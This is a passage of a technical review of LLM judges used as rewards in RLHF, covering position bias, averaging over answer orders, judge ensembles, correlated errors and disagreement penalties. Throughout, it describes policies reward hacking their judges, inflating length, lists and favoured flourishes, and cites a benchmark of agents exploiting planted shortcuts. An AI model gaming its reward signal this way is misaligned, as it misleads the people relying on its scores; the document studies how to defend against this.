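**Averaging both orders.** In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) asked an LLM which of two responses was better, took its probabilities for "1" and "2", and averaged each response's probability over both orders. They trained a reward model on the resulting soft labels, such as 0.6 for one response and 0.4 for the other. *HRLAIF* (2024) likewise averages each response's score over two comparisons. Xu and colleagues compare each response with a reference that the policy writes by always choosing its most likely next token.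 They use the average directly as the GRPO reward, which is 0, ½ or 1.

**A verdict that changes when the answers are swapped can be counted as a tie.** If a tie is worth half a win, this gives the same reward as averaging the two win-or-lose verdicts. In Soumik's tests, counting ties this way raised agreement with people by 0.7 to 4.7 points on MT-Bench, which compares ordinary chat answers. It lowered agreement by 1.5 to 11.1 points on LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially attractive, partly because the scoring counts a tie as an error whenever the human label names a winner. In training, a tie would withhold a useful signal without rewarding the wrong answer.

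A stricter version discards inconsistent pairs, as Xu and colleagues do when they build preference pairs for DPO. In *When the Judge Acts* (2026), a judge picked the best of several images, and its choice changed with their order on 54% of prompts. On the remaining prompts, it beat random selection by 0.123 on the study's quality measure, compared with 0.047 over all prompts. Discarding inconsistent cases leaves fewer but more reliable labels, and it probably removes many of the close comparisons.

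**Randomising the order** needs only one call per comparison. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) used it for a judge that ranked five responses at a time. The judge ranked each position first between 17.9% and 22.4% of the time, close to the 20% expected without bias, so a second call would help little.

In *JudgeLM*, Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) added a reversed copy of each comparison to a judge's training data. The share of verdicts that stayed the same when the answers were swapped rose from 73.5% to 78.9%, while agreement with GPT-4, which had supplied the labels, rose only from 75.9% to 76.5%. Training on 100,000 examples instead of 3,500, without reversed copies, raised consistency more, to 82.6%.

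Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, trained judges with GRPO and gave a reward only when the judge picked the better answer in both orders. A judge that always chose the first answer would get a reward half the time under an ordinary accuracy reward, but never under this one. On JudgeBench, a set of hard comparisons, the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders rose from 32.3% to 42.0% for the 8-billion-parameter judge and from 48.6% to 60.0% for the 70-billion-parameter judge. The training also taught the judges to reason about the answers, so the gains can't all be credited to the consistency reward.

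Xu and colleagues shuffled the order of the answers while training their judge, Rubric-ARM. When the order changed, its accuracy varied by an average of 1.3 points across six benchmarks, compared with 22.1 points for RRM-7B. The two judges differ in many other ways, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from shuffling.

The cost in training depends on what the judge compares. For a GRPO group of eight responses:

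| Procedure | Calls, each response against one reference | Calls, every pair in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 8 | 28 |
| Averaging both orders | 16 | 56 |
| Tie if the orders disagree | 16 | 56 |
| Judge trained for consistency, one order | 8 | 28 |

Comparing every pair in a group of G responses once takes G(G − 1)/2 judge calls, so doubling the group roughly quadruples the number of calls. A judge that scores each response alone needs only G calls and can't have position bias, because it never sees two responses together. Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a judge of this kind, rewarding it when it gave the better response in a pair the higher score.

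The second call also reduces ordinary noise. If each call has random error with variance s², a single call in random order has total error variance s² + c². Averaging both orders lowers this to s²/2. Two calls in independently random orders would give (s² + c²)/2, so deliberate swapping is better for the same number of calls. If c is small, the difference is negligible, and a developer might do better to use the extra calls to judge more responses.

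### How position bias reaches the policy

Randomizing the order turns position bias into noise, because the policy can't control where its responses appear. In the example above, a quarter of random orderings put response 2 first and response 3 second, and the worse response then gets the higher reward. The reverse ordering is just as common, so over many groups neither response benefits from its position.

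A fixed order can also be harmless if the reward is the margin. When the policy's response always comes first and the reference second, every margin in the group rises by the same c, which GRPO removes when it subtracts the group's mean. But if the reward is the verdict, a fixed order can change which responses training reinforces. In the example, responses 2, 3 and 4 win when they come first, so training reinforces them equally, even though response 2 is worse than the reference. When the responses come second, training reinforces only response 4. The order changes how good a response must be to win, and a large enough bonus makes every response win or every response lose.

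Position bias can turn into a lasting preference for certain content if that content tends to appear in the same slot. Suppose a developer labels pairs in which the newer model's answer always comes second, using a judge that favours the second slot. A reward model trained on these labels scores one answer at a time, without its position, but it can learn to favour the newer model's style. The policy can then learn that style. Cai and colleagues found a similar effect in rankings of models. When they showed 95% of the pairs in one order to five order-sensitive judges, a ranking method that ignored order became markedly worse at predicting human choices, while a method that estimated each judge's position bias separately stayed stable.

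### Policies trained with swapped comparisons

Lee and colleagues' results suggest that even a judge with strong position bias can be useful when its judgments are averaged over both orders. Their smallest labelling model chose the same slot in both orders on 56% of pairs, compared with 18% for the largest. Human raters still preferred summaries from a policy trained with the smallest labeller over those from the starting model 68% of the time, close to the 71% for a policy trained with the largest.

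They also had the small model score single responses from 1 to 10 and used those scores directly as the reward. Raters preferred the resulting policy to the one trained on the same model's pairwise labels in 60% of comparisons. Scoring responses one at a time eliminated position bias, but the new setup also eliminated the separate reward model, so either change could explain the gain.

Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, using rewards averaged over both answer orders. The model's average score on tests of instruction following and chat rose from 46.8 to 55.4, compared with a rise to 52.3 when another judge, RM-R1, supplied the reward. Again, the judges differ in more than position bias, so swapping may not explain the whole gap.

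Neither team reports a matched policy trained without swapping. The direct evidence for swapping, tie rules and consistency training covers only the judge's accuracy and consistency. The benefit of these methods to a trained policy is an inference from the mathematics above.

Swapping also barely changes the judge's other preferences. In Soumik's tests, it changed style bias by no more than 0.06, since a judge that favors markdown does so in either position. A less noisy reward could even help the policy learn that preference sooner.

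## When does averaging several judges cancel their errors?

Swapping the order of the answers doesn't remove a judge's bias toward markdown, but another judge may not share that bias. In the simplest ensemble, several judges score each response and the reward is the mean of their scores.

Take the flourish from the earlier examples, which starts out in 1% of responses and earns an undeserved 0.2 points from one judge. If that judge sits on a panel with four others that ignore the flourish, the mean contains a bonus of only 0.04. The share of responses with the flourish after training then depends on the strength of the KL penalty, β:

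| β | One judge | Five judges, one with the bias | Five judges, all with the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7% | 1.5% | 7% |
| 0.02 | over 99% | 7% | over 99% |
| 0.01 | over 99% | 36% | over 99% |

Averaging five judges' scores reduces a bias that only one judge has to a fifth of its strength, but the flourish that judge favors still spreads if the penalty is weak enough. The other four judges also add their own biases, each at a fifth of its strength. Averaging does not reduce a bias that all five share.

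### How many judges a panel is worth

A judge's error on a response is its score minus the true quality. Suppose that each of J judges has errors with variance σ², and that the errors of two judges have an average correlation of ρ. The variance of the mean error adds up J variances and J(J − 1) covariances, then divides by J²:

variance of the mean error = [Jσ² + J(J − 1)ρσ²] / J² = σ² · [1 + (J − 1)ρ] / J

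With n independent judges it would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

effective number = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

Five judges with a correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to 5/3.4, or about 1.5, independent judges. As the number of judges J grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, so no panel with this correlation can be equivalent to more than 1.7 independent judges.

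| Judges | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 32 | 4.4 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| No limit | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1.7 |

Survey statisticians use the same formula, because ten people from one household tell a pollster less than ten strangers do.

Averaging can reduce error only to a limit because part of the error is the same for every judge. If each judge's error is the sum of this shared part and an independent private part, averaging J judges divides the private part's variance by J and leaves the shared part unchanged. When each judge's error has variance σ² = 1 and any two judges' errors have correlation ρ = 0.6, the shared part has a variance of 0.6. Going from one judge to five cuts the private variance from 0.4 to 0.08, while the shared variance stays at 0.6.

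Error here includes both bias and noise. If all the judges overrate responses with flourishes, their errors rise together on those responses, which raises the correlation ρ.

### Why search makes the remaining error matter

Best-of-n tends to pick a response that the judges overrate. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a limit on the damage when a system draws K candidates and keeps the one with the highest mean score:

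expected overstatement ≤ b + √(2v · log K)

expected loss of quality ≤ 2√(2v · log K)

The overstatement is the chosen response's mean score minus its true quality. The loss of quality is the true quality of the best of the K candidates minus that of the chosen response. The logarithm is natural, and v is the variance of the mean error (or a slightly larger number if the errors are not normally distributed). The average amount by which the judges overscore responses to this prompt is b, which is the same for every candidate, so it drops out of the second line.

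Suppose each judge's error has a standard deviation of 0.2 and b is zero. The limits on the expected overstatement are:

| Candidates | One judge | Five judges, ρ = 0.6 | Five independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| 64 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| 4,096 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.36 |

The limit keeps growing as candidates are added, but slowly: squaring their number raises it by 41%. If one judge reaches a given limit at K candidates, a panel reaches it at K raised to the power of the panel's effective number of judges. A single judge reaches 0.58 at 64 candidates and the correlated panel at about 450, while five independent judges would reach it at about a billion.

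The result depends on two assumptions. First, large errors must be no more common than under a normal distribution with variance v. Measuring the variance does not establish this, because a judge that gives full marks to one very rare, worthless output can have a small error variance and still fail badly under search. Second, the candidates must come from the distribution on which the errors were measured. Afrin and Shihab extend the proof to searches that react to earlier scores, but only if large errors remain as rare at every step. Reinforcement learning can break that condition, since the policy moves towards whatever the judges overrate.

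These are also upper limits, and actual losses can be much smaller. In 120 simulated settings with normally distributed errors, the average overstatement never exceeded 56% of its limit, and the average loss of quality never exceeded 12%.

Afrin and Shihab also tested real reward models. In one experiment, panels of these models chose among up to 32 responses from each of two small language models, and a held-out reward model from the Llama family served as the gold judge. Four judges from three model families counted as about 1.5 independent judges, and two from the same family counted as about 1.1.

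| Source of the 32 responses | Overstatement, one judge → four | Loss of quality, one judge → four |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 1.19 → 0.80 | 1.80 → 1.62 |
| Qwen, 0.5 billion parameters | 1.27 → 0.69 | 1.72 → 1.45 |

The scores became much less inflated, but the choices improved only a little.

The figure of 1.5 may be too low, because a gold judge makes errors of its own. Subtracting its score from every panel member's score adds the same error to each measurement, which makes the panel members' errors look more correlated than they are. Suppose the judges' errors have variance 1 and a true correlation of 0.5, and the gold judge has independent errors with variance 0.5. The measured correlation is (0.5 + 0.5)/(1 + 0.5), or 0.67, so four judges appear to count as 1.3 independent judges instead of 1.6. This problem matters in practice because candidate gold judges can disagree. Afrin and Shihab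 compared two from different families and found that the judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

In another experiment, they avoided the problem by using mathematics questions with an answer key. Choosing among 32 responses by the mean score of five judges gave a correct answer on 10.0% of the 120 test questions, 2.8 percentage points more than the average single judge (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). At least one of the 32 responses was correct on about 37% of the questions, so the panel usually failed to pick a correct response when there was one. No other way of combining the scores did reliably better than the plain mean, including taking the lowest score, penalising disagreement, and giving less weight to judges with correlated errors. But only 3% of the responses, which came from a small model, were correct, so the experiment could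 easily have missed a modest difference.

### Different pretraining, different errors

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) tested how different the members of a reward model ensemble need to be. The researchers pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five versions of each size differed only in their random seed, which determined the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. The researchers then fine-tuned each version into a reward model five times, again with different seeds, producing 25 reward models of each size for each of three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, replying helpfully in a conversation, and summarising news articles without factual errors.

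The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out data similar to their training data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points, but they still disagreed about which response was best. When two of the largest models each picked the best of 16 Reddit summaries, they agreed 57% of the time if they shared a pretraining run and 40% of the time if they did not.

Eisenstein and colleagues built two kinds of five-member ensembles. A fine-tuning ensemble used one pretraining run and five fine-tuning seeds, while a pretraining ensemble used five pretraining runs. The table shows how often the response with the highest mean score beat one from the starting policy. The results are for the largest reward models, and the gold judge is an even larger T5 model.

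| Task | Single reward model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, best of 64 | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Helpful replies, best of 32 | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

Reinforcement learning put more pressure on the judges. These are the gold judge's average scores for policies that learned to give helpful replies from the smallest reward models:

| β | Single reward model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
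|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

As the KL penalty weakens, quality rises and then falls in every column. The pretraining ensemble reached a higher peak than the others and lost less quality afterwards, so it delayed exploitation longer but did not prevent it.

With the largest reward models, the ensembles' gold scores were still rising at the weakest penalty tested. But the gold judge was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so it may have shared some of their errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues used PaLM 2, which was not trained on this data, to compare the responses instead, they found more cases where quality fell as the policy moved further from its starting point.

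### Errors that every member shared

Eisenstein and colleagues also looked for habits that the policies had picked up in training, using the medium-sized reward models. A policy trained on a pretraining ensemble picked up much the same habits as policies trained on its individual members:

- In the conversation task, the share of replies containing a list rose to about half, both for the ensemble and for three of its five members. In the human preference data, lists appeared in only about 8% of replies, whether people had preferred or rejected them.
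- Reddit summaries became twice as long, and the longest passage copied from the original post also doubled. People had slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, but training took both far beyond anything in the preference data.
- News summaries became shorter and left out numbers. This makes factual errors less likely, but it also makes the summaries less informative. On this task, the two kinds of ensemble performed about equally well and only slightly better than a single model.

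The ensemble's members learned from the same preference data, and changing the random seed doesn't fill the gaps in that data. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models can disagree about responses near the boundary between good and bad, yet all make the same error on responses unlike any in their training data. Optimisation moves the policy towards these unfamiliar responses.

A panel's effective number of judges can therefore fall during training even if the judges themselves don't change. Suppose five judges all add an undeserved 0.2 to the score of any response containing the flourish, and each judge's private error has a standard deviation of 0.1. If these responses make up a share p of the total, the shared error has a variance of p(1 − p) · 0.04.

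| Share of responses with the flourish | Correlation of errors | Effective number of judges |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.04 | 4.3 |
| 8% | 0.23 | 2.6 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.7 |

The errors of these five judges look almost independent on the starting policy's responses, but they stop looking independent as the policy learns the one feature that all five overrate. A correlation measured on the audit distribution can fail to show this at all.

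### One model in place of several

Running five judges takes five times as much compute as running one, so researchers have looked for more efficient substitutes. WARM, a method by Ramé and colleagues, averages the weights of several reward models to make a single model. Averaging the weights gives exactly the average score when the score is a weighted sum of the inputs. In a deep network it gives only roughly the average score, and only if the models have stayed close to a common starting point. This rules out combining models from separate pretraining runs, which *Helping or Herding?* found to be the most effective kind of diversity.

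Another design uses one shared network with several output layers, each learning its own score. *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) cites a comparison in which giving each ensemble member its own small set of added weights (LoRA) reduced exploitation more than giving it only its own output layer.

Fu and Xue's method makes eight copies of some of a language model's layers, called experts. One, the shared expert, processes every token, and a router chooses two, four or six of the other seven. After training on preference data, the method merges the experts into one set of layers. The shared expert gets a fixed weight of 0.75, and the method fits the other weights to 1,000 preference pairs.

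They tested the merged reward model by training a 1.1-billion-parameter policy with PPO, using a 13-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge. With an ordinary reward model, the gold score rose early and then collapsed. With the merged model, the gold score peaked higher and then declined, but stayed well above the ordinary model's final score. GPT-4.1 nano also compared the policies' responses. The policy trained on the six-expert merged model beat one trained on the mean of four reward models in 22.0% of comparisons and lost in 17.6%, with the rest tied. The four-expert version won 11.8% and lost 17.1%.

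| Reward model | Training time | Time per batch |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 hour | 382 ms |
| Ensemble of four | 4 hours | 1,544 ms |
| Merged experts | 2 hours | 382 ms |

The merged model thus performed about as well as a small ensemble while using only as much compute to run as a single model. It may not have done so by cancelling errors, because all eight experts start as identical copies. The ordinary reward model was also a weak baseline. It picked the preferred answer in only 44.6% of pairs on a test of helpfulness, which is worse than guessing.

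### How independent are current judges?

Language models tend to make the same mistakes, so LLM judges from different companies may still share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Two models agreed more on wrong answers if they came from the same company or had the same architecture. They also agreed more if both were accurate, even when their companies and architectures were different.

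*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority answer of 100 human annotators counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel was equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, while independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on less than one. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, only slightly more than the best single judge at 71.8%. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached 94%. By the same measure, ten human annotators were equivalent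 to nearly six independent ones.

On RewardBench, where the judges compared two responses as they might in training, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.0 independent judges. Their majority vote was correct 92.7% of the time, compared with 95.5% for the best single judge.

More recent and more accurate models are no more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, alone and alongside other judges, on 400 pairs from RewardBench:

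| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Correlation of errors | Effective number | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier and five open models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The panel with the lowest effective number had the most accurate majority. The effective number measures how much averaging reduces the judges' errors, regardless of how many they made to begin with. The error variance of a judge that is right 92% of the time is 0.92 × 0.08, or 0.074, compared with 0.224 for one that is right 66% of the time. Dividing each variance by the panel's effective number gives 0.052 for the three frontier models and 0.081 for the five open ones. On a second dataset, about safety, the frontier models lost most of their advantage in accuracy. The mixed panel's majority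 did best there, at 71.3% compared with 68.0% for GPT, Claude and Grok.

The average correlation can also hide a group of judges that tend to make the same mistakes. In Hossain and colleagues' main panel of ten judges, the majority was wrong on 319 pairs. Removing one cluster of judges with correlated errors made the majority right on 104 of those pairs.

### What lowers the correlation?

Asking the same model several times adds little. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports correlations of 0.94–0.97 between repeated votes by a Qwen3 judge and 0.66–0.71 for a MiniMax judge. At 0.95, five votes count as 1.04. Other changes have had mixed results:

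| What differs between the judges | Effect on the correlation of errors |
|---|---|
| Random seed in judge training | Two Qwen judges still correlated at 0.36–0.39, compared with 0.24 on average between different models (Hossain and colleagues) |
| Prompt style | No difference within or across styles on RewardBench (Hossain and colleagues) |
| Model family | 0.39 across families, about 0.44 within them (Kohli) |
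| Company, among frontier models | 0.42 across companies, 0.40 among Gemini models (Hossain and colleagues) |
| Level of capability | 0.07 between frontier and small open models (Hossain and colleagues) |

Having every judge reason step by step before answering made matters worse in Kohli's tests, raising the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

Mixing strong and weak judges gives the largest reduction, but weak judges also make more mistakes. Using only the strongest judges loses most of the benefit of a panel. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-judge panels drawn from the top five small models was right 89.61% of the time and cost three times as much as the best single judge, which was right 89.55% of the time.

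A few well-chosen replacements may avoid much of this trade-off. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) collected answers from 32 models on three language tasks. By the formula above, the 32 models counted as only 2.0 to 2.2 judges. The researchers then took the five or seven most accurate models and tried every way of replacing one or two of them, on these tasks and a fourth about toxic comments. In every case, at least one change improved both the majority's accuracy, by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, and the diversity of the panel's errors, by 25–56% on a related measure. These gains came from replacing models ranked between first and sixth in accuracy with models ranked between 15th and 32nd.

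The accuracy gains are small, and some may be luck, since the search chose from thousands of panels using the same questions that measured their accuracy. Finding such a panel also requires correct answers for a sample of questions. The sample would need renewing as training changes what the policy writes.

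## What does disagreement between judges reveal, and what does it miss?

Averaging a panel's scores hides how much the judges disagree. A response that three judges score 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 gets the same reward as one they score 1.0, 0.4 and 0.4, although in the second case at least one judge must be badly wrong. Several methods therefore give less reward, or none, to responses whose scores are spread widely.

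### Three rules

Two of the rules come from Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. If R₁ to R_J are the scores of J judges, the rewards are:

lowest score: min(R₁, …, R_J)

variance penalty: mean − λ · variance

The first rule gives a response a high score only if every judge rates it highly. In the second, λ sets how much a given amount of disagreement lowers the score.

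Liu and colleagues use a third rule, which ignores a response when its highest and lowest scores are too far apart. They replace its reward with the average reward of the remaining responses in the group. Its advantage is then zero, so training doesn't push the model toward or away from that response.

Here is one group of four responses under all three rules, with λ = 1 and a maximum gap of 0.3 between scores. The last five columns are GRPO advantages.

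| Response | Judges' scores | True quality | Unbiased judge | Mean | Lowest score | Variance penalty | Dropping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6 | +0.17 | −0.58 | +0.65 | +0.20 | −1.41 |
| Exploits one judge | 1.0, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.4 | −1.18 | −0.58 | −0.39 | −0.88 | 0 |
| Good but unusual | 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 | 0.8 | +1.52 | −0.58 | −1.43 | −0.88 | 0 |
| Flourish that all overrate | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.5 | −0.51 | +1.73 | +1.17 | +1.55 | +1.41 |

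Every rule reinforces the flourish. Unlike the mean, the lowest score and the variance penalty rank the exploit below the ordinary response. But they also discourage the best response in the group, because one judge scored it too low. The best response has the same mean and variance as the exploit, so the variance penalty gives them the same score.

I chose these numbers to make the problem visible.

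Being cautious when judges' scores differ widely helps in practice only if the gap more often comes from one judge overrating a bad response than from one underrating a good one.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the mean, the lowest score and the variance penalty are all versions of one formula:

reward = −t · log(average of exp(−R/t) over the judges)

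The formula becomes more cautious as t shrinks, moving from the mean toward the lowest score. In between, it is roughly the mean minus the variance divided by 2t, which is the variance penalty. This approximation can be too harsh. For the exploit in the table, with t = 0.1, the full formula gives 0.44, but the variance penalty gives 0.6 − 0.08/0.2 = 0.2, which is lower than any judge's score. The variance is also hard to estimate from a small panel. With five judges and normally distributed scores, the estimate's typical error is about 71% of the true variance.

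### The first tests, and later ones

Coste and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters as the gold judge to label pairs of responses. In one version of the data, they flipped 25% of the labels because human annotators disagree at roughly that rate. They then trained ensembles of five much smaller reward models on identical data, changing only the random seed.

In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, ensembles of 44-million-parameter models improved on a single model's final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. These figures include ensembles that used plain averaging, so the two cautious rules do not account for all of the gain. With noisy labels, though, the gold score eventually fell under plain averaging but not under the cautious rules.

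Reinforcement learning was a harder test. Without a KL penalty, the cautious rules reduced the decline in the gold score but did not prevent it. Adding a small penalty of 0.01 prevented the decline throughout the 3,000-step run, with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which also limited real improvement.

Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the five models disagreed. When they trained the policy on the mean score with noisy labels, the variance between the models grew about 2.5 times, so the policy was moving towards responses on which the models disagreed. With the variance penalty, the variance grew by only about 20%.

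Later tests were less favourable. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with ensembles of four reward models and found that quality still declined under both cautious rules. They attribute the decline to unfamiliar responses. Their reward models agreed with the gold judge on 75.9% of comparisons when the policy's response resembled the reward model's training data, but on only 58.1% when it did not. This fits Eisenstein and colleagues' suggestion that ensemble members share errors on unfamiliar responses.

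Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, got a worse result when they trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts. Before reinforcement learning, its summaries beat human-written ones in 15.7% of the gold judge's comparisons. Training on one reward model raised this to 21.0%, but training on a cautious ensemble lowered it to 6.1%. One of the resulting summaries mostly repeated the word "help". Using larger reward models in the ensemble did not improve the result. The test differed from the earlier one because the ensemble had three members and the penalty used the standard deviation instead of the variance, but it shows that penalising disagreement can make a model's output worse.

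### Dropping responses: RaRE

Liu and colleagues call their method RaRE. It combines the dropping rule with a measure of each judge's own confidence. A judge rates a response from 1 to 5, and RaRE reads the probability that the judge gives to each rating. It uses the average of this distribution as the judge's score and its variance to set the judge's weight:

weight = 1 / (1 + variance of the judge's rating)

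Suppose one judge is certain of a 4, while another is split evenly between 1 and 5. The second judge's average is 3, with a variance of 4, so its weight is 0.2. The combined rating is (4 + 0.2 · 3)/1.2, or 3.83, compared with a plain average of 3.5. RaRE then drops the response if the judges' ratings differ by more than a set share of the scale, which was 30%, or 1.2 points, in the medical runs.

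The table gives scores on HealthBench, the set of medical questions from earlier sections. GPT-4o-mini graded the responses, and GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from a different family, later regraded most of them.

| Training judges and method | Graded by GPT-4o-mini | Graded by GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini alone | 0.296 | 0.285 |
| DeepSeek alone | 0.338 | 0.332 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 0.339 | 0.308 |
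| Gemini and DeepSeek, mean | 0.307 | not reported |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, mean with dropping | 0.347 | 0.322 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, confidence weights | 0.330 | not reported |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, confidence weights with dropping | 0.364 | 0.355 |

The plain average of Gemini and DeepSeek scored higher than one of the judges alone and lower than the other. Dropping about 5% of responses raised the average's score to 0.347. The best version of RaRE, which used a different pair of judges, reached 0.364.

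GPT-4o-mini was both a training judge for that best version and the evaluator, so the policy might simply have learned that judge's preferences. The second grading, by an independent grader, suggests that this is not the main explanation, because RaRE still came first and its lead over the best single judge shrank only from 0.025 to 0.023. The policy trained on GPT-4o-mini alone lost more, as expected if it had learned some of that judge's preferences. But the claim for the simpler method did not hold under the independent grader, where averaging Gemini and DeepSeek with dropping scored below DeepSeek alone.

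It is also unclear how much the dropping itself contributes. When GPT-4o-mini alone supplied the reward and DeepSeek only helped decide which responses to drop, the score rose from 0.339 to 0.342. Results with the Gemini and DeepSeek pair depended erratically on the threshold:

| Share of responses dropped | Score on 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.314 |
| 2% | 0.273 |
| 5% | 0.330 |
| 9% | 0.301 |
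| 14% | 0.251 |

Some of these differences probably reflect chance variation between training runs, since ignoring 2% of responses should not do much harm if ignoring 5% helps. The published error margins for HealthBench reflect only variation from the choice of prompts. On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions with an answer key, RaRE scored 0.412 and the best single judge scored 0.406, but the difference was not statistically significant over five runs.

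In one example from Liu and colleagues, a response said that doctors could override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow, although the rubric required the opposite. GPT-4o-mini rated it 4.99 and a newer DeepSeek model rated it 1.96. In four runs with this pair of judges, GPT-4o-mini gave the higher rating to 99.6% of the dropped responses, so the disagreement mostly showed that it was the more lenient judge.

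A difference in leniency is not always a problem for training. If one judge rated every response to a prompt 1.5 points higher than the other, GRPO would cancel the difference, but the dropping rule would discard the whole group. Afrin and Shihab show that such offsets add to measured disagreement even when the judges rank responses identically. Subtracting each judge's average score for the prompt before comparing the judges' scores would avoid this.

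### When every judge is wrong

Low disagreement between judges is weak evidence that they are right. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a test of whether AI agents exploit planted shortcuts, compared two LLM judges with human labels on cases chosen for their difficulty. Each judge matched the human label in 19 of 25 cases, or 76%. When the two judges agreed, they matched the human label in 18 of 23 cases, or 78%, so they were hardly more reliable on these cases when they agreed. Yue and Vance find that when several judges share a doubt, having them vote as a jury does not remove it, and training turns it into refusals.

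Disagreement measures only the errors that judges do not share. If every judge adds 0.2 for a flourish, the spread is zero, and so is the penalty. For judges with equal error variance σ² and no constant offsets, the variance splits exactly into two parts:

σ² = expected disagreement + variance of the mean's error

Suppose five judges each have an error variance of σ² = 1. If the correlation between their errors is 0.2, the expected variance between their scores is 0.64 and the error variance of their mean score is 0.36. If the correlation is 0.6, the variance between their scores falls to 0.32, but the error variance of the mean rises to 0.68. So if two panels have equally accurate judges, the panel that disagrees less has the less accurate mean score.

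No cleverer statistic can get around this. Suppose all the judges give a response 0.7. Perhaps its true quality is 0.5 and they have all overrated it by 0.2, or perhaps its true quality is 0.7 and they are right. The scores are the same either way. Afrin and Shihab's proof extends this to every response at once. Each judge's score is the true quality q plus an error e, and for any function h of the response that averages zero:

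q + e = (q + h) + (e − h)

Adding h to the true quality and subtracting it from every judge's error therefore leaves every score unchanged, along with anything computed from the scores alone, including their spread and correlations. Telling the two cases apart requires outside evidence of quality or another assumption about the errors.

Penalising disagreement may even steer a policy towards errors the judges share. The penalty lowers the reward for exploiting a single judge but not for fooling all of them, which can lead to bias substitution. A low spread at the end of such a run is weak evidence that the scores are accurate, because the policy has been trained to produce it.

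### Auditing with two anchors

The outside evidence could come from an anchor, a separate measure of quality such as a gold judge. But an anchor's own errors can pass for errors that the judges share, as with the gold judge in the previous section. Afrin and Shihab's remedy is to use two anchors with independent errors. If e is the error of the panel's mean, and a₁ and a₂ are the anchors' errors, then:

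average of (e − a₁)(e − a₂) = variance of e

Multiplying the panel's differences from two anchors gives the panel's squared error plus other terms, which average to zero if the three errors are uncorrelated and each averages zero. Suppose the panel's error has a variance of 0.6 and each anchor's has a variance of 0.5. The mean squared difference between the panel and one anchor is then 1.1, while the average product of the panel's differences from both anchors is 0.6.

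The method fails if the anchors share the panel's bias. If both anchors also add 0.2 for the flourish, the 0.2 cancels in both brackets and the audit does not detect it. Two more language models are a poor choice of anchors for this reason, and Afrin and Shihab recommend anchors that work in different ways, such as an exact verifier and a held-out judge. But an exact verifier can measure the panel's error without a second anchor, so the method would be most useful on open-ended tasks, where good anchors are hardest to find.

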